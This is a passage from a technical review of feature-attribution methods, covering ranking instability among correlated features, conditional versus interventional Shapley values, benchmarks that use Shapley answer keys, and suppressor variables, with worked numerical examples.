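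Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to classify as smaller or greater than five. The digit's shape determined the label. Each image also had a colour, which was easy to learn but usually less predictive, and a watermark in its last column of pixels, which could be highly predictive but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. To estimate L for each feature, they measured how quickly a network learned that feature when it was the only useful one. They measured a trained network's reliance on each feature with permutation importance, the shuffling method.

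Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on shape when trained on more. In a second set of experiments, reliance on shape peaked at an intermediate amount of data, then shifted to the watermark as the data increased. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts a sharp switch. Two benchmarks could therefore share a generator, a mask and an architecture but need different model-reliance ground truth because one has a larger training set.

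For fully redundant features, the saving in c is zero, so the formula has no switching point and implies that the model relies on the simpler feature however large the training set is. Marty and colleagues did not test this case, but the prediction fits what Shah and colleagues found with digits and photographs.

### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

When one feature is much easier to learn than the other, retraining tends to produce the same choice. When the two are about equally easy, the random seed can decide. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a theorem about rankings of such features. They start with a number for each feature's importance in each model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many examples, and define three properties of a ranking:

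- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training can produce.
- It is complete if, for every two features, it places one above the other.

According to the theorem, no ranking of collinear (strongly correlated) features can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof assumes that, for two such features j and k, training can produce a model f in which j is more important and a model f′ in which k is more important. Suppose a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features higher, say j. Because it is stable, it keeps that order for f′. But k is more important in f′, so a faithful ranking must place k above j, which is a contradiction. If the ranking places k higher instead, the same argument applies to f.

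Swapping two inputs shows why the assumption is reasonable. If j has the higher importance in a model, exchanging j and k gives a new model that uses k exactly as the original used j, so k has the higher importance. The two models have the same error if j and k play the same role in the data. In the copied-feature example, the swap turns the model x1 into the model x2.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, since one fixed list can't match two models that disagree, and Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often retrained models disagree, which correlation alone doesn't determine. In a breast cancer dataset, two tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48 per cent across 50 retrained models, close to the maximum of 50 per cent. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, had a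 flip rate of only 2 per cent because the two measurements differed clearly in importance. The phrase "under collinearity" in the paper's subtitle is therefore too broad, because the features also need to be similarly important.

To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each one they trained 20 models with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, changing only the random seed. They examined every pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. In 52 datasets, or 68 per cent, at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent, meaning that at least three of the 20 models disagreed with the rest about which feature ranked higher. This happened in 35 per cent of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 per cent of those with 20 or more.

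The survey's percentages show that some instability is common, but not that the most important features usually change places. A single unstable pair makes a dataset count as unstable, and larger datasets have many more pairs. The criterion also doesn't account for how much the features matter, so two nearly useless features that swap places near the bottom of the ranking count as much as two at the top.

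Some of the paper's results for specific model types are weaker. Caraker and colleagues state that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group. But when two features are exact copies, every way of dividing the weight between them, from none to all, is equally good, and the lasso can keep two imperfectly correlated features if both help. For sequential trees, their basic formula predicts that the dominant feature in a group with correlation 0.9 gets 5.26 times as many splits as the others. In their tests, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three.

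A ranking that changes when the model is retrained can still be faithful each time. If one training run produces a model that uses only x1 and the next produces one that uses only x2, an attribution method should give all the credit to x1 for the first model and to x2 for the second. Caraker and colleagues accept this, and write that an unreplicable ranking "faithfully reflects that specific model". In their simulation of a lender with 25 retrained models, the main reason for refusal depended on the model for 43.2 per cent of 6,602 rejected applicants. This is a good reason to worry about how the lender trains its models, but the lender uses only one of them to make the decision, and the main reason given for that model's decision can correctly identify what the model used.

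Stable rankings don't identify the generating features either. XGBoost produced identical rankings for all 50 seeds when its random sampling of rows and columns was switched off, because it then breaks every tie the same way. Training on different subsets of the rows made the rankings unstable again.

### Averaging over models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, is to train many models, usually 25 or more, and average each feature's importance across them. With M independently trained models, the variance of the average is 1/M of the variance for a single model. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7 to 3.7 per cent.

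The flip rate for the pair of tumour measurements fell much more slowly with averaging. It was 44.8 per cent for single models, 45.2 per cent for averages of ten and 29.8 per cent for averages of 25. It reached zero for averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there may have been only one such average to compute.

Averaging can't determine the order of features that are truly interchangeable. Their averages get closer as M grows but almost never become exactly equal, so each feature remains equally likely to rank higher. But an analyst can compare the gap with its variation across models and report a tie when it is no larger than chance would produce. The ranking then becomes stable because it leaves tied features unordered.

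Averaging also loses information about individual models. Suppose that half of the retrained models use x1 and the other half use x2. The average gives each feature half of the credit, although no model divides its reliance that way. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but the rejected applicant wants to know which feature this particular model uses. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average.

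Averaging attributions across models also does not move them towards the data-generating ground truth when every model has the same preference. Each time the linear model is retrained with x2 = 10·x1, x2 gets about 99 per cent of the output, so the average is about 99 per cent too. Shah and colleagues' networks all ignored the photographs, so averaging their attributions would give the photographs no credit.

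Another option is to report the range of a feature's importance across all the good models, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews several such methods and concludes that importance is better reported as a range than as a single value. For x1 and its exact copy, with weights between 0 and 1, the range for each feature runs from no reliance to complete reliance. This range is accurate and shows the redundancy, but it again describes the data and a class of models.

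*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that explanations should show how equally good models differ, and that they should depend only on how a model behaves on realistic inputs. These two aims are hard to reconcile when features are exact copies. The models x1 and x2 agree on every realistic input, so their outputs differ only on unrealistic inputs where the copies disagree.

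## Removing a feature by conditioning or by intervening

An attribution method can therefore distinguish the models x1 and x2 only by running them on inputs that never occur. Some versions of SHAP do this and others don't. They differ in how they remove a feature, and they can assign different attributions to the same feature of the same model.

### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the players are the features and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) stand for the output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the credit of feature i is

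φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1, 2}) − v({2}) ]

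The credits of all the features add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output.

The formula does not define v. A model that takes twenty numbers cannot run on three, so it still needs values for the other seventeen. The usual solution is to average the model's output over possible values of the missing features, and two rules for choosing those values are common. Here x_S denotes the known values and X_R the remaining features.

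- Conditional removal draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ].
- Interventional removal draws them from their distribution regardless of the known ones: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ].

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains the difference with a table of data. Conditional removal keeps only the rows that match the known values and averages the model's outputs on them. Interventional removal keeps every row, replaces the values in the known columns with the known values, and then averages the model's outputs. If only a patient's high glucose level is known, conditional removal averages over patients with high glucose, who also tend to be heavier. Interventional removal averages over all patients, with each patient's glucose set to that same high level.

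The two rules agree when the features are independent. When features are dependent, interventional removal breaks the dependence between known and missing features but keeps the dependence among the missing ones. Conditional removal is also called observational or on-manifold, and interventional removal marginal or off-manifold, where the manifold is the region of realistic inputs. Other rules replace missing features with a fixed value such as zero, or draw each missing feature separately, which breaks every dependence. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight variants, including these.

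### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a very small example to argue against conditional removal. The two features are again exact copies, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model is f = x1. For the input (1, 1), the two rules give these values of v:

| Known features | Conditional removal | Interventional removal |
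|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

The rules differ only when x2 alone is known. Under conditional removal, x1 must also be 1, so the expected output is 1. Interventional removal still draws x1 at random, so the expected output stays at 1/2. Under conditional removal, the credit of x2 is ½(1 − 1/2) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and x1 also gets 1/4. Under interventional removal, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0.

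This result is consistent with the dummy axiom, which says that Shapley values give zero to a player who contributes nothing. The axiom concerns contributions to v rather than f, and under conditional removal x2 contributes to v because learning its value changes the expected output. Janzing and colleagues accept that no axiom fails, but reply that users care whether f depends on x2.

Conditional removal also gives the same credits to models that agree on the data. It runs them only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so for each of the models x1, x2 and 5·x2 − 4·x1, both features get a credit of 1/4. Interventional removal gives x1 and x2 credits of 1/2 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 1/2 for the second, and −2 and 2.5 for the third. If a benchmark's mask contains only x1, half of the total conditional credit falls inside the mask, whichever of these models training produced.

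Ordinary correlation has the same effect. Suppose that x1 and x2 are standard Gaussians (bell-shaped, with mean 0 and variance 1) with a correlation of 0.9, and that f still returns x1. At (1, 1), knowing that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x1 from 0 to 0.9. The conditional credit of x2 is then ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for x1. Interventional removal gives 1 and 0. For a linear model β1·x1 + β2·x2 and a correlation of ρ, Rozenfeld derives the conditional credit of x1 as

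φ_1 = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2)

and the credit of x2 is the same with the indices swapped. Even a correlation of 0.2 gives the ignored feature a credit of 0.1 at (1, 1).

Conditional removal can give nonzero credit to conditionally irrelevant features. In both examples, x2 adds nothing once x1 is known, but it still gets credit because the Shapley average includes the order in which x2 comes first. Interventional removal gives zero credit to every functionally irrelevant feature, but a feature with zero credit is not necessarily functionally irrelevant. In a linear model, the interventional credit for x1 is its weight times its difference from the mean, β1·(x1 − μ1), so a feature that the model uses heavily gets no credit when its value is average. This would count as a miss against a mask that lists the features the model uses.

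The formula may also explain why conditional removal does not stabilise the rankings of correlated features. At (1, 1), the gap between the two conditional credits is (1 − ρ)(β1 − β2). This is smaller than the gap between the weights but has the same sign, so if retraining reverses the order of the weights, it also reverses the order of the credits. Caraker and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to conditional SHAP. In their simulation, where the two features' true coefficients differed by 0.10, the flip rate was 47.9 per cent with one mode of the SHAP software and 33.7 per cent with its interventional mode. They describe this as evidence about the software, not as a test of exact conditional values.

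### Features in the world and inputs to the program

Janzing and colleagues defend interventional removal by distinguishing the features of a real object from the numbers a program receives as inputs. If a patient loses weight, their blood pressure may fall, and predicting by how much requires causal knowledge about bodies. But overwriting the weight recorded in the hospital's software changes neither the patient nor the blood pressure recorded next to it.

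In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the inputs in S to the values x_S, as opposed to observing that they have those values. Setting some inputs has no effect on the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output is therefore

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

which is the formula for interventional removal. Y is the program's output here and not a fact about the patient. The derivation uses only one causal fact, that the inputs determine the output, and this is true of any program. It does not matter whether weight affects blood pressure, blood pressure affects weight, or diet affects both.

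Observing an input's value, unlike setting it, also gives information about correlated inputs. If diet raises both weight and blood pressure, patients with a high weight tend to have high blood pressure too. The model's average output for these patients then reflects its use of both inputs, so conditional removal attributes some of the effect of blood pressure to weight.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but approximated it with the interventional formula, which they justified by assuming independent features. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional formula gives the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve the approximation by estimating conditional distributions made it worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists KernelSHAP, the general-purpose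 SHAP algorithm, as meant to compute conditional values but actually computing interventional ones. It classes the original SHAP algorithm for decision trees as conditional, but notes that the algorithm gives no credit to variables missing from the trees. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) found that this tree algorithm's results roughly follow the interventional ones. A method's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate which removal rule it uses. According to *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), interventional removal is the version widely used in practice.

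Rozenfeld makes a stronger argument against conditioning. A causal version of the Shapley value credits a feature with its effects through other features. In the example with two identical features, it gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2 if x1 causes x2, and the reverse if x2 causes x1. Averaging the two cases gives each feature 1/4, which is its conditional credit. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats a correlation as causation in both directions at once and is fundamentally flawed. The calculation is right, but it is an objection only to reading the credits as causal effects. Measuring how much learning x2 changes the expected output requires no causal assumption, and 1/4 is a correct answer.

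### Impossible inputs

Interventional removal also has a serious problem, because it can run the model on inputs that never occur. In the example, computing v({1}) means running the model on one such input, (1, 0), half of the time. This is harmless for f = x1, because the formula determines the output everywhere. A trained network's outputs on such inputs may be arbitrary, because training constrains it only where there are data. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Kumar and colleagues describe a table in which x3 is the product of x1 and x2, so almost any substitute for x3 breaks the equation. Frye and colleagues show that splicing some pixels of one handwritten digit into others produces highly unrealistic images.

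Two networks with the same outputs on all realistic inputs can have different interventional credits. Frye and colleagues note that if the other features determine a person's sex, one can replace the sex input with a formula based on those features. The new model does not use the sex input, so its interventional credit for sex is zero, but it makes the same decisions as before. They tested an approximate version by training a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5 per cent of the data. Its interventional credit for sex was zero, while the conditional credits of the two networks were similar.

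The zero correctly indicates that the new network has stopped using the sex input. But it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the decisions still differ between men and women, because the network can get nearly the same result from correlated features. Kumar and colleagues recount an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates. Those models use the protected feature in every real decision, so giving it little credit is wrong even as a description of the model.

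Frye and colleagues also report that interventional values are often incorrect, but this result depends on how they defined a correct explanation. They generated 10,000 points, 99 per cent ordinary and 1 per cent outliers, each with 20 features. In an ordinary point, all 20 features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five are readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector made of random trees, classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as correct only if the first five features received the five largest credits. Interventional removal failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often.

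The first five features are the ones that were altered, so this is a data-generating ground truth. A point is an outlier because its first five features disagree with the other fifteen. Changing either group to match the other would make the point ordinary, so an accurate detector could well depend on both. The experiment also provides separate evidence of a problem with splicing. Combining features from two ordinary points can create an outlier, and the forest often gave outlier scores to inputs that were supposed to represent a normal background.

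Rozenfeld replies that poor extrapolation is a practical problem that better data or a better-behaved model can reduce, whereas the flaw in conditioning is conceptual. This seems reasonable for a table with a few correlated columns, but less convincing for images, where nearly every substitution is unrealistic.

Conditional removal has practical problems too. With d features, exact values require up to 2^d different conditional distributions, so in practice the analyst has to train another model to estimate them. Frye and colleagues offer two such models, one that learns to fill in the missing features realistically and one that learns v(S) directly. Any errors in these models enter the explanation. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) adds that people can manipulate even accurately calculated conditional values through the model's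 behaviour off the manifold. Exact conditional values don't depend on impossible inputs, so this presumably works through inputs that are possible but extremely rare.

Conditional credits also depend on which features the analyst lists, as Kumar and colleagues show with a duplicated feature. Suppose A and B are independent fair coin flips and the model returns 1 only when both are 1. At (1, 1), each gets a credit of 3/8. Adding C, an exact copy of B, leaves the outputs on realistic inputs unchanged, but A's credit rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each. Together, B and C get 1/3, which is less than B's original 3/8. Two fairness audits of the same decisions could therefore disagree because only one included a redundant column. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and interventional rules a catch-22.

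### Proposed compromises

In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) keep conditional removal but split each feature's credit into two parts. When feature i joins the known features, they first change only that input and keep the distribution of the missing features fixed. The resulting change in the output is the interventional part. They then condition the distribution of the missing features on feature i as well, and the further change in the output is the dependent part.

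In their example, f = x1, and x1 and x2 are binary features that agree 70 per cent of the time. At (1, 1), x1 gets a credit of 0.4, all interventional, and x2 gets 0.1, all dependent. If x1 is a previous conviction, x2 is race and the output is the predicted risk of reoffending, a defendant can see that the model doesn't use race directly. If x1 is a high heart rate, x2 is obesity and the output is the risk of a heart attack, a patient can see that obesity matters through heart rate. But the dependent part comes from correlation, so it can't establish that losing weight would lower the patient's risk. The interventional part also differs from the usual interventional credit, which would be 0.5 for x1, and the method still requires conditional distributions.

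Other proposals add causal knowledge. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, average only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. When x2 is a copy of x1, they give all the credit to x1. If the model returns x2 and ignores x1, this attribution matches the benchmark's mask perfectly but credits only the feature the model ignores.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) notes that theoretical criteria for choosing v have appeared only recently. It favours rules that assign credit according to the structure of the model's formula, such as the separate terms of x1 + x2 + x1·x2. Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler approach for future work, which is to rewrite the model in terms of independent underlying factors. These factors would have to be found first, but conditioning and intervening would then give the same result, and changing one factor would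 never produce an impossible input.

### Being true to the model or to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that interventional removal suits questions about a particular model, while conditional removal suits questions about the process that generated the data. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, agrees that neither rule is better in general, because the choice depends on the question being asked.

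When a model is optimal, conditional removal gives credits that depend only on the data. An optimal model's output f(x) is the true probability of the label given all the features. Averaging it over the missing features given the known ones produces the probability of the label given the known features alone, so v(S) = p(y | x_S) for every optimal model. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicts whether people have taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and computed how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional credits of the original forest. When a model is not optimal, its conditional credits also reflect its errors, so Michiels and colleagues describe them as true to both the model and the data.

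To illustrate their position, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model never received body-mass index, so interventional removal gave body-mass index no credit. When they added it to the list of features to explain, conditional removal gave it credit and gave the other features less. They suggest that conditional removal could reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature its designers had left out, but acknowledge that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

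The loan experiment used a logistic regression to predict whether applicants to LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, would default. Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. They recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which a logistic regression is linear. The log odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

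That outcome was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional credit β1·(x1 − μ1) is exactly the change in the output from setting the feature to its average, so the ranking and the test measure the same thing. Michiels and colleagues repeated the experiment with a linear model of house prices and found the same advantage, which they say is expected for this reason. When they replaced features with the values that the unchanged features would predict, ranking by their own interventional part worked best, as their formula also implies. The loan experiment confirms that interventional credits describe the model's inputs, but it doesn't show that applicants could follow the advice, because actually raising one's income may also change several other inputs.

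For the biological case, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random to be the causal ones and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso on the simulated responses, ranked the genes by their average credit, and counted how many of the 40 had appeared by each position in the ranking. Both rules did better than a random ordering, and conditional removal found more of the causal genes than interventional removal.

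The gene experiment scores attributions against the features that generated the response. Suppose that the lasso drops a causal gene and keeps a correlated neighbour that had no effect on the simulated response. An attribution that is faithful to the model gives the causal gene no credit, which counts as a miss. Conditional removal gives the causal gene some of the neighbour's credit, which moves it up the ranking and counts as a success. The lasso's weights show exactly which genes it uses, but they aren't used in the scoring. Chen and colleagues say openly that in biological discovery they don't care about the particular model. Their result is good evidence that conditional removal can help to find causal genes, but not that conditional credits describe models more accurately.

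They also replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties and so spreads weight over correlated genes. With interventional removal for both models, the elastic net's ranking contained more of the causal genes than the lasso's, an improvement that came entirely from the change of model. The elastic net did about as well as the lasso with conditional removal, but fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities for conditional removal took six hours on a laptop.

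Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model in most uses of attribution. A benchmark that scores attributions against the data-generating features is closer to their gene experiment, and it can favour conditional removal for the same reason.

### Shapley values as an answer key

A benchmark can use the trained model's exact Shapley values as the answer key instead of masks. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) does this in a library called XAI-Bench. The library draws features from known distributions, such as correlated Gaussians, so it can calculate the conditional distributions exactly, which is impossible with real data. Its GT-Shapley score is the Pearson correlation between a method's scores for an input and the exact Shapley values for that input, so the best possible result is 1. Taking the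 key from the trained model rather than from the formula behind the labels removes one source of error.

A Shapley key also depends on a rule for removing features, and the standard definition of GT-Shapley removes them by conditioning. In the Gaussian example, f = x1 and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9. If we add an independent feature x3, which the model also doesn't use, the key at (1, 1, 1) is (0.55, 0.45, 0). A method that computes interventional credits exactly returns (1, 0, 0), and its GT-Shapley score is only 0.64. If the key were interventional, a method that computes conditional credits exactly would score 0.64 instead.

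The published scores differ in the expected direction. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on five Gaussian features with pairwise correlations of 0.5. SHAP had a GT-Shapley score of 0.810, and SHAPR, a version that estimates conditional distributions, had 0.930. With a decision tree and simulated data modelled on a wine-quality dataset, the scores were 0.825 and 0.945. Liu and colleagues explain the gap by noting that SHAPR was designed for correlated features. That is true, but SHAPR also estimates the same quantity as the key, while the standard SHAP software largely estimates a different one. It is unclear from the scores alone how much of SHAP's shortfall comes from poor estimation. XAI-Bench also offers interventional versions of its measures, which might well reverse the order of the two methods.

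The removal rule also affects XAI-Bench's "faithfulness" measure, which removes one feature at a time, conditional on all the others, and correlates the changes in output with the method's scores. If x2 is an exact copy of x1, removing x1 doesn't change the output, even when the model uses only x1. Liu and colleagues report that most methods become less faithful as the features become more correlated, with LIME losing as much as 90 per cent of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Some of this decline may come from the measure itself. In a linear model, removing a feature conditionally changes the output by the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the value predicted from the other features. At a correlation of 0.99, this difference is mostly noise and is only weakly related to the feature's distance from its mean, which determines its interventional credit. Even perfect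 interventional credits would therefore appear less faithful as correlation increased.

Liu and colleagues follow Chen and colleagues in recommending interventional expectations for explaining a refused loan and conditional expectations for finding causal features in genetic data. A reader who sees only the table of scores could easily miss this advice.

### What authors should state

The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items for any study that uses attributions:

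1. the model, its training and the exact output to explain, such as a probability or a raw score
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the rule for missing features, or the distribution of the perturbations
5. the path or sampling scheme
6. which axioms the method satisfies under these choices
7. the approximation error, number of samples and random seeds
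8. the result of a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. the known failures that could affect this particular use

The third and fourth checklist items cover whether to use conditional or interventional removal. Without them, according to the survey, "the Shapley value" of a feature is underdetermined. For tabular data, the survey recommends interventional removal by default, with a discussion of conditional values when features are structurally connected, such as when one column is a function of another. When two methods disagree, it advises researchers to check that both explain the same output with the same removal rule and baseline, and then to measure their approximation errors, before reporting a real disagreement. The survey offers the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed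 standard.

One of their worked examples is a credit-risk model with 14 features, explained using interventional removal and 1,000 reference samples. Under the tenth item, they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so interventional values give too little credit to their joint effect. But interventional values need not do this. In the Gaussian example, conditioning and intervening both give the correlated pair a total credit of 1 and differ only in how they divide it. Without a stated question for the attributions to answer, there is no standard for judging that either division gives too little credit.

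The checklist covers the attribution method, but a benchmark with a Shapley key should also report the removal rule used for the key. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues went further and computed a separate reference for each of their eight variants. The error they report for a variant therefore measures only how well they approximated it, not any difference between its definition and the key's. No variant was best on all of their other measures.

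## Features a model uses although they do not predict the label

Redundant features make the data-generating and model-reliance ground truths differ because a model can get the same information from more than one feature. A suppressor variable makes them differ even when there is only one best model. It is independent of the label but improves prediction because the model can use it to subtract noise from another feature.

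### Subtracting noise

Suppose one microphone records a voice, s, and the hum of a machine, d, while a second microphone, next to the machine, records only the hum. The features are x1 = s + d and x2 = d, and the label is s. If s and d are independent standard Gaussians, the best predictions are as follows.

| Features available | Best prediction of s | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
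| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 | x1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 |

On its own, x2 is worthless. Added to x1, it removes all of the remaining error.

When two features are exact copies, a perfect model can ignore either one, but here it needs both. Since s and d can take any pair of values, every perfect predictor must equal x1 − x2, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. The label affects only x1, so the data-generating ground truth contains only x1, while the model-reliance ground truth for this predictor contains both features. Benchmark designers require high accuracy so that the model will rely on the features in the mask. Here that requirement makes the model also use x2, which is outside the mask, because a model that uses only x1 can't get its error below 1/2.

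*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A disease is equally common in both sexes, but the normal level of a physiological marker for it differs between them. A model that receives the patient's sex can subtract the right baseline and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor.

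### What Shapley values give to x2

The model is linear with a weight of −1 on x2, so the interventional credit of x2 is −(x2 − its mean). This equals −x2 because the mean is zero. The credit of x1 is x1.

The output is s, so the expected outputs that conditional removal needs are the predictions in the table, and the credits are

φ_1 = ½ [ x1/2 − 0 ] + ½ [ (x1 − x2) − 0 ] = 3x1/4 − x2/2

φ_2 = ½ [ 0 − 0 ] + ½ [ (x1 − x2) − x1/2 ] = x1/4 − x2/2

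Conditional removal also leaves x2 with some credit. x2 receives none when it is added first, because the hum carries no information about the voice, but it receives some when it is added after x1. If the voice is 1 and the hum is −1, then x1 is 0, x2 is −1 and the output is 1. Interventional removal gives all of the output to x2, and conditional removal splits it equally between x1 and x2. Averaged over all inputs and ignoring signs, x2 receives about 41 per cent of the credit under interventional removal and 31 per cent under conditional removal.

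Because x1 − x2 is an optimal model, its conditional credits depend only on the data. A feature can therefore receive credit that is "true to the data", as Chen and colleagues use the phrase, without predicting the label by itself.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-class version in which the noise in the two features can have any correlation. Whenever that correlation is not zero, both kinds of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor, as do gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations (the smallest change to the input that reverses the decision). Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the suppressor can have the larger weight, in one of their cases more than twice that of the informative feature.

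### A common effect of two causes

In causal terms, x1 is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. Once we know the common effect of two independent causes, learning about one cause gives us information about the other. A loud reading on the first microphone could come from the voice or the machine, so learning that the machine was quiet makes a loud voice more likely.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. In their simplified model, glucose equals 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, 40 if the patient has diabetes, and some noise. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat. But if the test shows a glucose level of 130, the probability of diabetes in this model is over 99 per cent for a patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate and under 0.1 per cent for one who ate 100 grams, because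 the large breakfast already explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore give a large breakfast negative credit for diabetes, which a careless reader could mistake for a health benefit.

### Requiring an association with the label

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They call this the statistical association property and propose it as a necessary condition for importance, not a complete definition. The feature must be associated with the label on its own, so the property amounts to marginal relevance, and any credit for x2 violates it.

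Haufe and colleagues' reasons come from how people use attributions. An expert may reject a sound model because it seems to rely on something unrelated to the disease. A scientist looking for new associations may follow up a feature that has none. A person who wants to change an outcome may act on a feature that affects only the model's output. They also mention hiring models that put weight on a protected attribute such as sex. A nonzero score for sex could mean that the model exploits information it carries about job performance, or that the model subtracts its influence from another feature, which makes the output less dependent on sex.

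No method that examines only the model's function could tell whether x2 provides separate evidence about the label or cancels noise in x1, because that depends entirely on the data. The weights 1 and −1 would combine two separate pieces of evidence if x1 and x2 were independent measurements, but with the microphones the same weights cancel noise.

The usual faithfulness tests favor methods that give x2 credit. Replacing x2 with its average raises the error of x1 − x2 from 0 to 1, the same as always predicting 0. Shuffling x2 raises the error to 2, and even a model retrained without x2 has an error of 1/2. A method that gave x2 no credit would therefore do badly on a deletion test. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the tests have the same flaw as the methods.

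In 2021, Wilming and colleagues tested attribution methods on small images with a signal in the upper and lower left corners and a distractor in the upper left and upper right. The distractor varied independently of the class, but a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and scored each method against the pixels that carried the signal. At the stronger signal levels, the median AUROC of LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, not far above chance. Some methods assigned more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, which contained the signal without the distractor.

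Methods that use the covariance between features and the model's output scored best, with close to perfect scores at the strongest signal. One of them, Pattern, uses this covariance as each feature's score. The model x1 − x2 outputs s, so Pattern gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0.

### Reporting what changes the output

A score of zero for x2 would misrepresent the model, because raising x2 by 1 while x1 stays the same lowers the output by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues made a version of this an axiom, which says that a feature must get credit if an input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the output differs too. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) develops a general framework in which a feature's attribution in a linear model is its coefficient, or the coefficient times the feature's value, and x2 gets credit in both cases.

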